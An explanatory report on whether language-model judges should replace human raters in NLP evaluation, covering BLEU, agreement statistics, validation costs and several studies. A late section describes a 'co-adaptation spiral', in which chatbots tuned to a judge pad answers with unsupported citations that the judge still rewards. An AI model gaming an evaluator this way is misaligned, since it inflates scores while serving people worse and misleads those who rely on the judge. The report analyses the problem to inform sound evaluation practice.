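# Should language-model judges replace human raters in NLP research?

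## How NLP research rates text, and what replacing the raters would mean

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that builds systems to work with human language, for example by translating, summarising, answering questions or holding a conversation. Researchers have to show that the text their systems produce is good, and the method they trust most is human evaluation, in which people score, rank or label the text. These raters may be experts, students or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms. Since about 2023, many researchers have given the raters' job to a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An LLM used this way is called an LLM judge. Researchers disagree about whether LLM judges should replace human raters, and for what purposes.

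### Why open-ended text needs judgement

A program can check some kinds of output. It can compare the answer to a sum with the right answer, or run a piece of code to see whether it works. But a translation or a summary has no single right answer, so somebody has to judge it, which costs money and can take weeks.

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), proposed a way round this for machine translation. Their score measures how far a machine's translation overlaps with reference translations that people have written. The unit is the n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, a program counts the n-grams in the machine's text that also occur in a reference, and divides by the total number of n-grams in the machine's text. A word earns credit only as often as it occurs in any single reference. Without that rule, a "translation" consisting of the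 word "the" seven times would score 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat"; with it, the score is 2/7. The four fractions, *p*₁ to *p*₄, then go into one formula:

BLEU = BP × exp(¼ (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + log *p*₃ + log *p*₄))

BP is a penalty for texts shorter than the references. In the original test of three commercial systems and two human translators, BLEU ranked all five in the same order as the raters did.

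But overlap in wording is only loosely tied to quality. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), calculated that the pieces of one 18-word machine translation could go in at least 40,320 orders, most of them gibberish, without lowering its score. They also examined a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems in which raters ranked one entry first and BLEU ranked it sixth. Where the reference had "would boycott the conference", that entry had "will not attend the conference", and BLEU gives no credit for synonyms. Unusually, English speakers had edited the entry's output by hand. When it was excluded, BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in the raters' adequacy scores, up from 14%. BLEU worked as long as the systems being compared were similar.

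In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter later collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers. Most correlations for whole translation systems were 0.70 or higher, but they were poor for individual texts and for text generation other than translation. Even for a single task, translating German news into English, the correlation varied from 0.12 to 0.90 between years. Reiter concluded that BLEU suits quick checks during development but should not be the main evidence in a published paper. Newer metrics such as BERTScore compare meanings instead of strings, but unlike an LLM judge, they still need a reference text.

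### One evaluation, with raters and with a judge

Suppose a team wants to know which of two programs, A and B, writes better summaries of news articles. It picks 50 articles and has both programs summarise each one, which makes 100 summaries. This is an ordinary size for such a study. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences. Among the papers that reported these numbers, the median study had 100 items and four raters.

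The team then recruits and instructs its raters. These may be a few experts or a larger group of ordinary readers, and the choice matters because experts' opinions predict readers' opinions only to a limited extent. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) describes a careful version of this stage, with native German speakers living in Germany, Austria or Switzerland as raters. The researchers asked them to judge the language and disregard the content as far as they could, and told them that the texts might contain errors but not that a machine had written them. Each rater began with a practice text of plainly high or low quality, which showed the researchers who was paying attention.

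Rating usually takes one of two forms. In the first, the rater sees one summary at a time and scores it from 1 to 5 on each quality under study. Good instructions define each score in words. In the translation evaluations that Callison-Burch and colleagues examined, a fluency score of 5 meant flawless English and a 1 meant incomprehensible. In the second form, pairwise comparison, the rater sees A's and B's summaries of the same article and picks the better one. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that choosing is easier than scoring because the rater doesn't have to keep the same standard from the first text to the last. However, a choice doesn't show how good either text is.

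Finally, the team averages the four raters' scores for each summary, then averages the results over all 50 summaries to get the program's score. If A scores 4.1 and B scores 3.7, the team should test whether chance alone could produce such a gap. But in the survey by van der Lee and colleagues, only a third of the papers with a human evaluation reported any statistical analysis of it.

Giving the same task to an LLM judge changes the procedure little. The team writes a prompt containing the article, one summary, a definition of fluency and the wording of the scale, and asks for a number from 1 to 5. The model returns the number, often with an explanation, and a script moves on to the next summary. For a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two summaries. For a judge panel, the team sends the prompt to several models and combines their scores. The averaging is the same as with human raters.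 *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judging in languages other than English, credits Zheng and colleagues with coining the term "LLM-as-a-judge" in 2023. The paper also distinguishes judging a system's output from annotation, in which a model labels data for later analysis or training. Bad labels in a training set also do damage, but errors in judging directly alter the conclusion about which system is better.

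### Reproducibility, reliability and validity

Reproducibility is how closely the results agree when someone repeats an evaluation. This definition follows metrology, the science of measurement, where reproducibility is a property of a measurement. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021) turned to metrology in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* after finding that NLP researchers used the word and related terms in conflicting ways. Researchers may keep the conditions of the repeat as similar as possible or vary them on purpose, for instance by recruiting new raters. A common statistic for the spread of the results is CV*, which expresses it as a percentage of the mean.

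Reliability is how consistent a measuring procedure's results are across repetitions or raters, and validity is whether the procedure measures what its users say it measures. A procedure can be reliable without being valid. Suppose a team scores the accuracy of summaries by counting their words, on the theory that longer summaries leave less out. Anyone who repeats the count will get the same numbers, so the procedure is perfectly reliable. But it is invalid, because a long summary full of falsehoods would score higher than a short, true one.

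*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an LLM judge asked to find false claims made by a group of cooperating AI agents. The judge counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake. Three better judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored their labels in the original way, because the question they were given was flawed.

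Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured both the consistency and the validity of LLM judges. Nine raters and two LLM judges scored the same 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every answer three times. One judge gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the raters' average were only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Both judges were small models, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, so these figures are a poor guide to the strongest judges of 2026. The raters also agreed with one another unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.967. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that a judge's consistency is not evidence of its validity.

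Most studies compare a language-model judge's ratings with those of human raters and treat a high correlation as success. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) objects that researchers have never settled what human judgement of text consists of or how to collect it, so a judge may correlate with something other than the intended quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proposes editing the text and checking how the judge responds. A valid judge changes its verdict when an edit alters the quality being rated, even if the edit is small, and otherwise keeps it. This test still needs human annotators to establish whether each edit alters that quality.

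### Agreement on texts and agreement on systems

Inter-annotator agreement is how far raters give the same items the same scores. The plain percentage can mislead. Imagine two raters who each label 90 of 100 summaries "faithful" and give the same label to 84 of them. Two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would already agree on 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance:

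κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

Correcting for chance thus reduces 84% agreement to almost zero. Krippendorff's alpha extends this correction to more raters and to numerical scales. In the survey by van der Lee and colleagues, one in eight papers with a human evaluation reported such a figure, most of them between 0.3 and 0.5. Low agreement may come from careless raters or vague instructions. It may also mean that readers differ about the text, which is itself a finding.

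Researchers can compare a judge with raters text by text (item-level agreement) or on the average scores or ranking of systems (system-level agreement). The two can differ sharply. Suppose raters give three summaries by program A the scores 5, 4 and 3, and three by program B the scores 3, 2 and 1. A judge gives A's summaries 3, 4 and 5, and B's 1, 2 and 3. Judge and raters both average 4 for A and 2 for B, so they rank the programs the same way, but the judge reverses the raters' order within each program. Such a judge could determine which program is better, but it should not be used to find the bad summaries. Papineni and colleagues accepted this limit for BLEU from the start, requiring it to match human judgement only on average over a whole test set.

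### Four things called replacement

Much of the disagreement about replacing raters comes from people using the word for different practices.

The most modest form of replacement is a faster check during development. A team that changes its system daily cannot run a human evaluation after every change, and an automatic score helps it drop bad ideas early. BLEU was designed for this. A wrong score wastes some of the team's time, but a later human evaluation can still catch the mistake.

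A judge can also supplement raters within one study. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a design in which the judge scores every output and raters score a subsample, which shows how far the judge is off. If the judge's average over 1,000 summaries is 4.2, and its scores on the 100 that people also rated averaged 0.3 higher than theirs, the simplest correction subtracts 0.3 to give 3.9. Using human ratings to check or correct a judge is called combination in this report.

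LLM judges replace human raters in the strict sense when researchers publish a comparison that reports LLM judgements but no human ratings of the same kind of output. Readers then have to trust that the judge is valid or rely on other people's studies of other texts.

The furthest step is to use a judge in place of feedback from users. Raters are already a substitute for users, since someone paid to score summaries doesn't need them for anything. Reiter compares raters' scores to surrogate endpoints in medicine, such as measuring the amount of virus in a patient's blood instead of how long the patient lives. Stronger evidence would come from real use, for example an A/B test that gives different users different systems and compares the outcomes. None of the 34 papers in Reiter's review had evidence of that kind. Van der Lee and colleagues found that 3% of papers tested whether a system achieved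 its purpose, compared with nearly 25% in an earlier survey covering 2005 to 2014. Even a judge that matches raters perfectly would therefore differ from users as much as the raters do.

### How practice has moved

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) made the largest count of how researchers rate text, in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (NLG is natural language generation, the production of text by machine). They had several LLMs read 14,171 papers from four NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025, and analysed 3,334 of them, all on text generation. Human annotators checked a sample of 110 papers and agreed with the LLMs in about 95% of cases on whether a paper used an LLM judge, and in 90% on whether it used human raters.

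Fewer than 1% of the papers used an LLM judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. Over the whole period, the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, so judges are now more common than human raters. Checks on the judges have not kept pace with their use. Of the 679 papers that used a judge, 254 (37%) explicitly compared it with human judgements. Another 179 used both a judge and human raters but reported no comparison, although about three quarters of these used both to measure at least one of the same qualities. The remaining 246, just over a third, used a judge and no human raters.

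It is harder to establish whether judges are replacing raters. After adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one, and concluded that growing use of judges does not mean that they are replacing raters. The regression supports only the narrower claim that the two methods tend to appear together. Teams that evaluate thoroughly may use more of every method, and comparing papers with one another cannot show whether the 246 teams without raters would have hired some in 2020.

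Few authors, then, openly defend replacing raters entirely, though more do it in practice. The case for replacement is that a judge can give similar scores faster, more cheaply and in a form that others can rerun. Chiang and Lee tested this possibility in an early experiment in 2023. Those who would retain raters hold that only people can establish whether a text serves people. Before LLM judges spread, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam had called human evaluation essential in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), with automatic metrics as its complement. Others would use a judge for most of the scoring and human ratings to correct its scores. They still have to work out how many human ratings a study needs and what statistical test a judge must pass before it can be used alone.

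## The case for automated evaluation

Researchers who favour LLM judges usually start with the flaws of human evaluation. It is slow and expensive, and its scores are unstable. A second team can seldom hire the same raters, and even the same raters may score the same texts differently the next time. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, tested whether a language model could avoid these problems by answering exactly the questions that raters answer. They submitted the paper in January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and believed they were the first to propose the idea.

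### An experiment with stories and news titles

Chiang and Lee took 200 short prompts from a Reddit forum, each with a story a user had written in response, and had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, write a story for each prompt. They cut every story to fewer than 150 words. They hired three certified English teachers as raters. Earlier research had found that teachers preferred the human stories to GPT-2's, while crowd workers could not tell the two apart.

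Each teacher scored every story from 1 to 5 on four qualities: how grammatical it was, how well its sentences fitted together (cohesiveness), how enjoyable it was (likability) and how relevant it was to the prompt. Chiang and Lee then asked four models the same questions without rewording them. The models replied in free text, and a script extracted the score. Three of the models scored each story three times to imitate three raters. ChatGPT scored each story once because OpenAI limited the number of queries.

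The table shows the mean scores, with the human-written stories first and GPT-2's stories second.

| Rater or judge | Grammaticality | Cohesiveness | Likability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English teachers | 3.76 / 3.56 | 4.29 / 3.19 | 3.78 / 2.59 | 3.35 / 2.38 |
| ChatGPT | 3.83 / 2.98 | 3.55 / 2.48 | 2.44 / 1.59 | 3.29 / 2.02 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.22 / 4.07 | 4.54 / 4.26 | 3.99 / 3.84 | 4.40 / 4.02 |
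| text-curie-001 | 3.19 / 3.23 | 2.82 / 2.82 | 2.85 / 2.86 | 3.06 / 3.01 |
| T0 | 2.55 / 2.44 | 2.98 / 3.02 | 3.18 / 3.00 | 2.93 / 2.82 |

The teachers scored the human-written stories higher on all four qualities. So did ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, then OpenAI's strongest instruction-following model, and the differences were statistically significant. The two weaker models showed no clear preference.

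However, human stories are easy to tell apart from GPT-2's. In one of the GPT-2 stories, a son is "gone" and a few lines later "is going to be okay". Research teams more often compare two systems of similar quality, so the size of the gap in scores matters. The teachers' scores for the two sets of stories were 1.19 points apart on likability and 1.10 apart on cohesiveness, while text-davinci-003's were 0.15 and 0.28 apart. A judge that shrinks large differences this much could easily miss a small one. ChatGPT's gaps, 0.85 and 1.07, were much closer to the teachers'.

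Agreement on individual stories was weak. Chiang and Lee measured it for text-davinci-003 with Kendall's τ, the share of story pairs that the judge and the teachers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The values ranged from 0.12 for the grammaticality of GPT-2's stories to 0.43 for their relevance. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.12 means that the judge and the teachers ordered 56% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. A τ of 0.43 means they did so for about 72%.

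The teachers agreed with one another little more than they did with the model. The average τ between two teachers ranged from 0.09 to 0.41, which was higher than their agreement with the model on grammaticality and cohesiveness but lower on likability. This comparison favours the model, though, because Chiang and Lee correlated the average of three teachers' scores with the average of three model scores, and averaging removes noise that remains when one teacher is compared with another. The low figures could mean that the model's scores did not reflect what the teachers saw, or that the teachers had no common standard for the model to match.

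Chiang and Lee also tried telling text-davinci-003 that it was a human worker hired to rate stories, or asking it to explain its score. Neither change moved any mean score by more than 0.23. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, from 1 to 0 moved the means by at most 0.17. The human stories still scored higher than GPT-2's in every version, but these shifts are as large as some of the gaps between the two sets. When the model had to explain itself, GPT-2's stories scored 3.98 for likability, almost the same as the human stories' 3.99 under the original wording. Chiang and Lee therefore limit their claim to comparisons that use the same instructions throughout.

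Chiang and Lee's second task was closer to the comparisons researchers need. An adversarial attack changes a few words of a text so that a classifier, here a program that sorts news titles by topic, gives the wrong answer. The new words are supposed to be synonyms but often aren't. One attack changed "Alltel buys Cingular properties" to "Alltel uses Cingular properties". Chiang and Lee had three teachers and ChatGPT rate 100 titles from each of three well-known attacks, TextFooler, PWWS and BAE. For fluency, the teachers gave the original titles 4.55 and the altered ones 2.17, 2.16 and 3.01 respectively. ChatGPT gave 4.32, then 2.12, 2.42 and 3.71. ChatGPT gave higher scores than the teachers for how well the titles kept their meaning, but both again rated BAE the best of the three attacks.

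The teachers' average fluency scores for TextFooler and PWWS were practically equal, whereas ChatGPT scored PWWS 0.30 higher. Chiang and Lee point out that two of the three teachers also preferred PWWS, and they conclude that ChatGPT's ratings matched the majority's preference. But a published comparison would normally report the averages, and only ChatGPT's averages showed a clear difference between the two methods.

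### Specification, independence and cost

Chiang and Lee's main argument from these results is that a researcher can specify an LLM judge exactly. If a paper states the model, the random seed and the sampling settings, another team can put the same questions to the same judge, whereas nobody can specify three English teachers this way. Chiang and Lee also caution that nobody can rerun the evaluation if the provider updates or withdraws the model.

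The caveat applied to their own study. They used ChatGPT through its website, where they couldn't control the sampling settings, and OpenAI has since retired text-davinci-003. T0 best met the argument's conditions because it was the only one of the four models that they ran from downloaded weights, but it could not reliably separate human-written stories from GPT-2's, so it was not good enough to use as a judge in 2023.

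*Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 language-model judges with human annotators on 1,994 items. The average Cohen's kappa between two annotators was 0.801. Two open-weight models, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, agreed with the annotators about as closely, at 0.811 and 0.812. A team can store either model and run it again years later, whatever its developer does.

Another argument is that an LLM judge can rate each text independently. People compare a text with those they have just read, so the order of the texts may affect the scores. The teachers said they needed five to ten stories to settle on a standard. An LLM judge can receive each story in a fresh prompt that contains none of the others.

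Such an effect may have occurred in Chiang and Lee's study, where the teachers rated all of GPT-2's stories before the human ones. When reviewers questioned this, Chiang and Lee hired three other teachers and mixed the stories. The human stories still won on three of the four criteria (cohesiveness, likability and relevance), but the gap in grammaticality fell from 0.20 to 0.01. The order may have caused the earlier gap, or the new teachers may have had different standards. Chiang and Lee concede that independent ratings have a drawback, since some researchers may want raters to adjust their standard as they see more of the material.

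The simplest argument for automated evaluation is cost. One teacher charged US$140 to rate 200 stories, while text-davinci-003 cost less than US$5. At that rate, three teachers rating all 400 stories cost US$840. Recruiting the teachers and collecting their scores took over a week, while querying the model took a few hours. A language-model judge also spares human raters from reading violent or hateful text.

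Later studies report very different savings. According to *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), Croxford and colleagues cut the time for evaluating clinical documents by 96% compared with human experts. Ahmed and colleagues, working on software engineering data, found that models could take over only 9–33% of the annotation without significantly changing agreement among the annotators, and even then the model's confidence had to be used to decide which items to give it. A team that has to collect human ratings to check its judge will also save less than the price per text suggests, unless it has many more texts to score.

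### One judge in place of many metrics

In *Text Style Transfer Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2023) make a different argument, about comparing results across papers. Text style transfer means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content, such as making a rude sentence polite. Researchers usually evaluate whether the style changed, whether the content survived and whether the result is fluent. Each aspect has many automatic metrics, and many papers use ones that are known to be poor or that nobody has validated against human raters. If one paper measures content with BLEU and another with a different metric, readers can't tell which system is better. Ostheimer and colleagues propose using a single LLM judge for all three aspects.

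Ostheimer and colleagues tested the proposal on sentiment transfer, where a system turns a negative restaurant review into a positive one or the reverse. An earlier study had published human ratings for 732 output sentences, 244 from each of three systems. Ostheimer and colleagues wrote 11 prompts for each aspect, with different wordings and scales. They converted the scores to a common scale and averaged them so that no result depended on the wording of a single prompt. With text-davinci-003, the averaged scores for style and content matched the human ratings better than the scores from any single prompt.

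The next table gives correlations with the human ratings, using Spearman's coefficient, which compares rankings. The first column shows the best older metric for each aspect: a trained style classifier, the word-overlap score METEOR, and perplexity, which measures how improbable a sentence is according to a language model.

| Aspect | Best older metric | text-davinci-003 | Falcon 40B | Llama 2 70B |
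|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style change | 0.497 | 0.574 | 0.307 | 0.178 |
| Content kept | 0.420 | 0.404 | 0.262 | 0.271 |
| Fluency | 0.232 | 0.571 | 0.476 | 0.599 |

The gain over older metrics was large for fluency, modest for style and absent for content. The open-weight models, Falcon and Llama 2, did well only on fluency. They also often failed to return a score that the script could read. Llama 2 70B failed in 31% of its answers about style and 29% of those about content, often because it wrote a long analysis and reached its score late or not at all. The figure was 8–10% for Falcon 40B and practically zero for text-davinci-003. Small changes in the prompt's wording could make this much worse. When one prompt called the two sentences "A" and "B" instead of "S1" and "S2", most of Falcon's answers became unreadable. Ostheimer and colleagues left out unreadable answers and scores outside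 the scale. They acknowledge that leaving out the out-of-scale scores may bias the results. Leaving out the unreadable answers carries the same risk if the missing sentences were the hard ones.

Ostheimer and colleagues present the method as a way to make NLP research more reproducible and more transparent. They call it transparent because a paper can disclose the whole procedure, including the model's weights, settings and prompts, and because the model can give a reason with each score. Both kinds of transparency are limited. The weights of text-davinci-003, the best judge overall, were never public, and the researchers themselves warn that a model's explanation may not match its score. A reader can therefore see what the researchers asked and what the model answered, but not how it reached that answer.

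Ostheimer and colleagues also recognise a further difficulty with the standardisation argument, which is that researchers can choose among language models just as they choose among metrics. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three judges apply the same written rules to the same chatbot replies. One rule forbids tricks for prolonging a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 found violations in 49.3% of the replies tested against that rule, and GPT-5.4 in 79.3%. Yet all three judges ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order overall, with correlations of at least 0.96. Two teams with different judges could therefore agree on which system is best, but they could not compare their scores. To standardise a field, researchers would have to agree on one judge and one set of prompts.

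Ostheimer and colleagues' evidence is mainly relevant to replacing older metrics. They do not report how closely the raters agreed with one another, so it is unclear whether a correlation of 0.57 is near the best any judge could achieve on these sentences.

### Claims that models match raters

Neither of the 2023 papers calls for an end to human evaluation. Chiang and Lee recommend LLM judges for quick checks during development and human evaluation before a system goes into use. Since then, some researchers have made stronger claims for LLM judges, usually on the grounds that a model agrees with people as closely as people agree with one another. If so, the argument goes, a disagreement between a model and a rater is no more evidence against the model than against the rater.

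Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) make the strongest claim of this kind in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took 14 political science studies that sort texts into categories, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent. All three, who are PhD students, labelled 100 texts from each study, and 13 models did the same with identical instructions. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, their agreement averaged 0.61 (Krippendorff's alpha), and every model except the oldest had an agreement with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, agreement among the human coders averaged 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44.

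People and models also had trouble with the same texts. In the first group of studies, the models matched the third coder about 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed on a text, and 66% when they disagreed. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague set of instructions, agreement among the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came close to the new level. They conclude that disagreement comes mainly from ambiguity in the texts and instructions, and that quality alone gives "little empirical basis for preferring attentive human coding".

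They also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the coders less than the models did. *NLG Evaluation* (2026) notes that crowd workers may also cheat by giving the rating task to a language model. The case for replacing crowd workers is therefore stronger than the case for replacing careful or expert raters.

However, the human standard in this study was low. The coders had no training and did not discuss difficult cases, and Nakamura and colleagues accept that a trained team would probably agree more closely. In one of the 14 studies, the coders' alpha was −0.02, no better than chance, so matching them there is not evidence that a model was accurate. Deciding whether a text belongs in a defined category is also a narrower task than deciding whether it is well written.

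Similar evidence comes from tasks closer to rating the output of NLP systems. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, ranked human annotators alongside automatic translation metrics and found that the best metrics often matched or outranked the humans. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors who checked whether a source passage supported a machine's answer. GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same label only 56% of the time when the assessors worked from scratch. But another person who re-examined cases of disagreement sided more often with GPT-4o, and some of the assessors' errors came from careless reading. Agreement rose to 72% when the assessors edited existing labels, though people may be reluctant to change a label they are given.

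Average agreement can hide where a judge fails. Huang, Zhu and colleagues had six people check the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.6 on 90 chatbot replies. The kappa between judge and people was 0.71, against 0.76 between people. In a second check, with 20 replies for each of nine rules, the figures were 0.65 and 0.73. The judge agreed with people 97.5% of the time on whether a chatbot had invented a personal life, but only 70% of the time on flattery, where two people agreed 90% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 replies per rule, but a study of flattery could not rely on the overall kappa.

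Some claims that model judges match human raters also rest on an uneven comparison. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) used three models to judge whether answers about contested events followed the factual account or a revisionist one. On a chance-corrected agreement scale similar to kappa, the models' majority vote scored 0.724 against the majority vote of five human raters, while the raters scored only 0.560 with one another. Ortu and colleagues infer that the judges are at least as consistent as people. But a majority vote cancels out individual errors, so two majorities tend to agree more than two individuals do. The check also covered only 30 answers, and Ortu and colleagues say the method cannot fully replace assessment by historians.

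The boldest version of the argument is that a model can be a better choice than one more human annotator. *AltRA-Test* (2026) contends this for some of the 71 judge-dataset pairings, out of 201, in which the judge passed its test for replacing a person.

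## The case for keeping human raters

Most claims for LLM judges, including the claim that a model can be a better choice than one more annotator, rest on agreement with human raters. Researchers who want to keep human raters reply that agreement is not enough. Some of their objections are to errors that better models may not make, such as favouring long answers. Their more basic arguments are about what a rating is and what it takes to trust one.

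### A reader's response and a prediction of it

Some qualities of a text, such as whether a summary gives the right date for a battle, don't depend on who reads it. A more accurate judge could replace the human raters who check them. Whether readers enjoy a story does depend on the readers, so a researcher studying enjoyment needs to measure their response. A language model can predict that response, perhaps very well, but somebody has to ask readers to find out whether the prediction is right.

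*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) objects to automated judgements of search results mainly because "LLMs are not people". A search engine exists to help someone find information, so only the person using the results can tell which ones helped. In *LLJ Cards* (2026), Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues endorse a similar view of summaries, whose usefulness depends on who reads them, for what purpose and when.

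A language-model judge's score for helpfulness is a prediction about people, and such predictions can fail badly. *NLG Evaluation* describes a study by Bean and colleagues of language models that answer health questions. The models did well when they received a written description of the case, and also when another language model played the user. They did much worse with real people, who often explained themselves in a confused way. The model that played the user did not score text, but a judge's score can go wrong in the same way.

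The best reply is that human raters are usually not the users either. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the data workers who label and rank text from end users and from people whom a system affects indirectly. If a doctor uses a model to write clinical notes, the doctor is the end user, the patient is affected indirectly, and a crowd worker who rates the notes is a data worker. Even an expert rater may be guessing. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) points out that professional assessors of search results mark a document as relevant if they would use it in a report, but they never write the report.

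Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) tested this reply at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*. They used feedback from people who had just made a search and marked the results as good, neutral or bad. The feedback came from about 50 countries and yielded about 2.5 million pairs of results in which one was better than the other. GPT-4 predicted these preferences better than any group of paid labellers. It was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, while Microsoft employees were 24% more accurate and the best crowd workers 19%. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4, because the team had picked the prompt that best matched such feedback.

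This result undermines the idea that paid raters speak for users, but not the argument from users. The team could tell that GPT-4 was more accurate only because searchers had said what they wanted. The argument would still apply however much LLM judges improved. It supports asking users, though, and hiring raters only where they resemble those users.

Another reply is that a prediction may be good enough, because researchers often need to know only which system is better. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) recounts Voorhees's finding that, although people disagree about which documents are relevant to a search, swapping one set of qualified assessors for another changed the ranking of search systems little. LLM judges' disagreements with people on individual items may also average out when researchers compare systems. According to *Narrative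 Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), LLM ratings correlate highly with human ones when researchers rank story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly on individual stories.

Even for ranking systems, whether LLM labels are adequate can depend on how researchers compute the scores. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, found LLM labels adequate for comparing systems on measures that give more credit for relevant documents near the top of the list, but not on measures that only count the relevant documents among the first ten. LLM labels can therefore be enough for ranking systems, but a team has to know that they work for its own texts and measure.

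### Validation brings back the cost

A judge that works on news summaries may fail on legal ones. To find out whether it does, the team needs human ratings of legal summaries, which the judge was supposed to replace. Reiter complains in *NLG Evaluation* that many researchers never check.

Checking LLM scores against human ratings can take a lot of work. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), a paper on story generation, reports three studies with native English speakers, paid US$35 an hour, to test its LLM-based scores. For the writing benchmark in *RAVEL* (2026), researchers trained annotators to rate nine machine-written texts for each of 200 tasks.

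Whether a judge still saves money after a human check depends on the number of texts. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* gives a cost of about 1 cent for each LLM judgement, and 25 cents for each human judgement in a similar earlier project. At those prices, raters would cost $25 for a study of 100 texts, the median size in the survey by van der Lee and colleagues. A judge would cost $1, but having people rate all 100 texts to check it would bring the total to $26. For 100,000 texts, raters would cost $25,000, while a judge plus a human check of 1,000 texts would cost $1,250. The objection is therefore strong for an ordinary academic study and weak for a search engine. A team can also save money by having people label only the items on which the model's confidence is low, as *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes, though it would still need some human labels to calibrate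 that confidence.

Human evaluation also has a recurring cost. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on business decisions, defends human evaluation as the best method for open-ended tasks. But it concedes that other experts would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models would eventually mean repeating the whole study because the original experts would no longer be available. A team that has validated a language-model judge can score a new system for the price of running the judge.

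This reply holds only if one validation is enough, and at Bing it was not. Thomas and colleagues report that trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's recent labels every week. The company has also had to collect harder test cases, because the old ones no longer separated good labellers from better ones. Small changes to the prompt's wording considerably altered the model's agreement with human labels, for no visible reason, so a team that edits its prompt should check the judge again.

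When researchers check a judge against human raters, the quality of the human evaluation also matters. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined how researchers evaluate long machine-written texts. At one large conference, the share of papers that used both a judge and human raters to assess the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. Papers that used raters to check a judge showed no obvious improvement in how they reported the human evaluation.

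Much better judges would weaken this argument but not remove it. If judges passed such checks on task after task, researchers could reasonably use smaller checks, but they would still need some human ratings to learn whether an unfamiliar task was an exception.

### When systems adapt to the judge

Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), gives another reason why one validation is not enough. Developers also use LLM judges to build systems, and these systems differ from the ones on which researchers validated the judge. Dietz calls the result a co-adaptation spiral.

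Suppose researchers have human raters and a language-model judge rate the answers of 50 chatbots, and the two rankings nearly match. The judge gives extra credit to answers with many citations, but this does no harm at first because the chatbots that cite more also happen to be more accurate. The researchers publish the result, and other teams start to rely on the judge.

Developers then build the judge into their chatbots. A chatbot might draft ten answers and show the user the one with the highest score, or its developers might use the judge to select training data. Dietz stresses that the gains at this stage are real, because people also prefer the new output. Bing had such a gain when it retrained part of its ranking system on GPT-4's labels, and Thomas and colleagues estimate that this single step brought about six months' worth of improvement.

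As more developers do this, nearly all chatbots add many citations to their answers, whether or not the citations support anything. Citations no longer indicate accuracy, but the judge still rewards them, so its scores now partly measure how much a developer has used the judge. Dietz compares this to BM25, an older formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. If researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's top 20, BM25 would get a perfect score without being a perfect search engine.

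The researchers cannot detect the problem with the original human ratings. If they repeat their validation, the judge's ratings will match the human ratings as closely as before, because the test contains only answers from the 50 old chatbots. They would need people to rate the new chatbots' answers. Without those ratings, companies and researchers may adopt systems that score higher but serve people worse.

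Dietz writes about search engines and systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, but the conditions for the spiral also exist elsewhere. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that developers use judges' verdicts to reward models during training and to filter machine-written training data.

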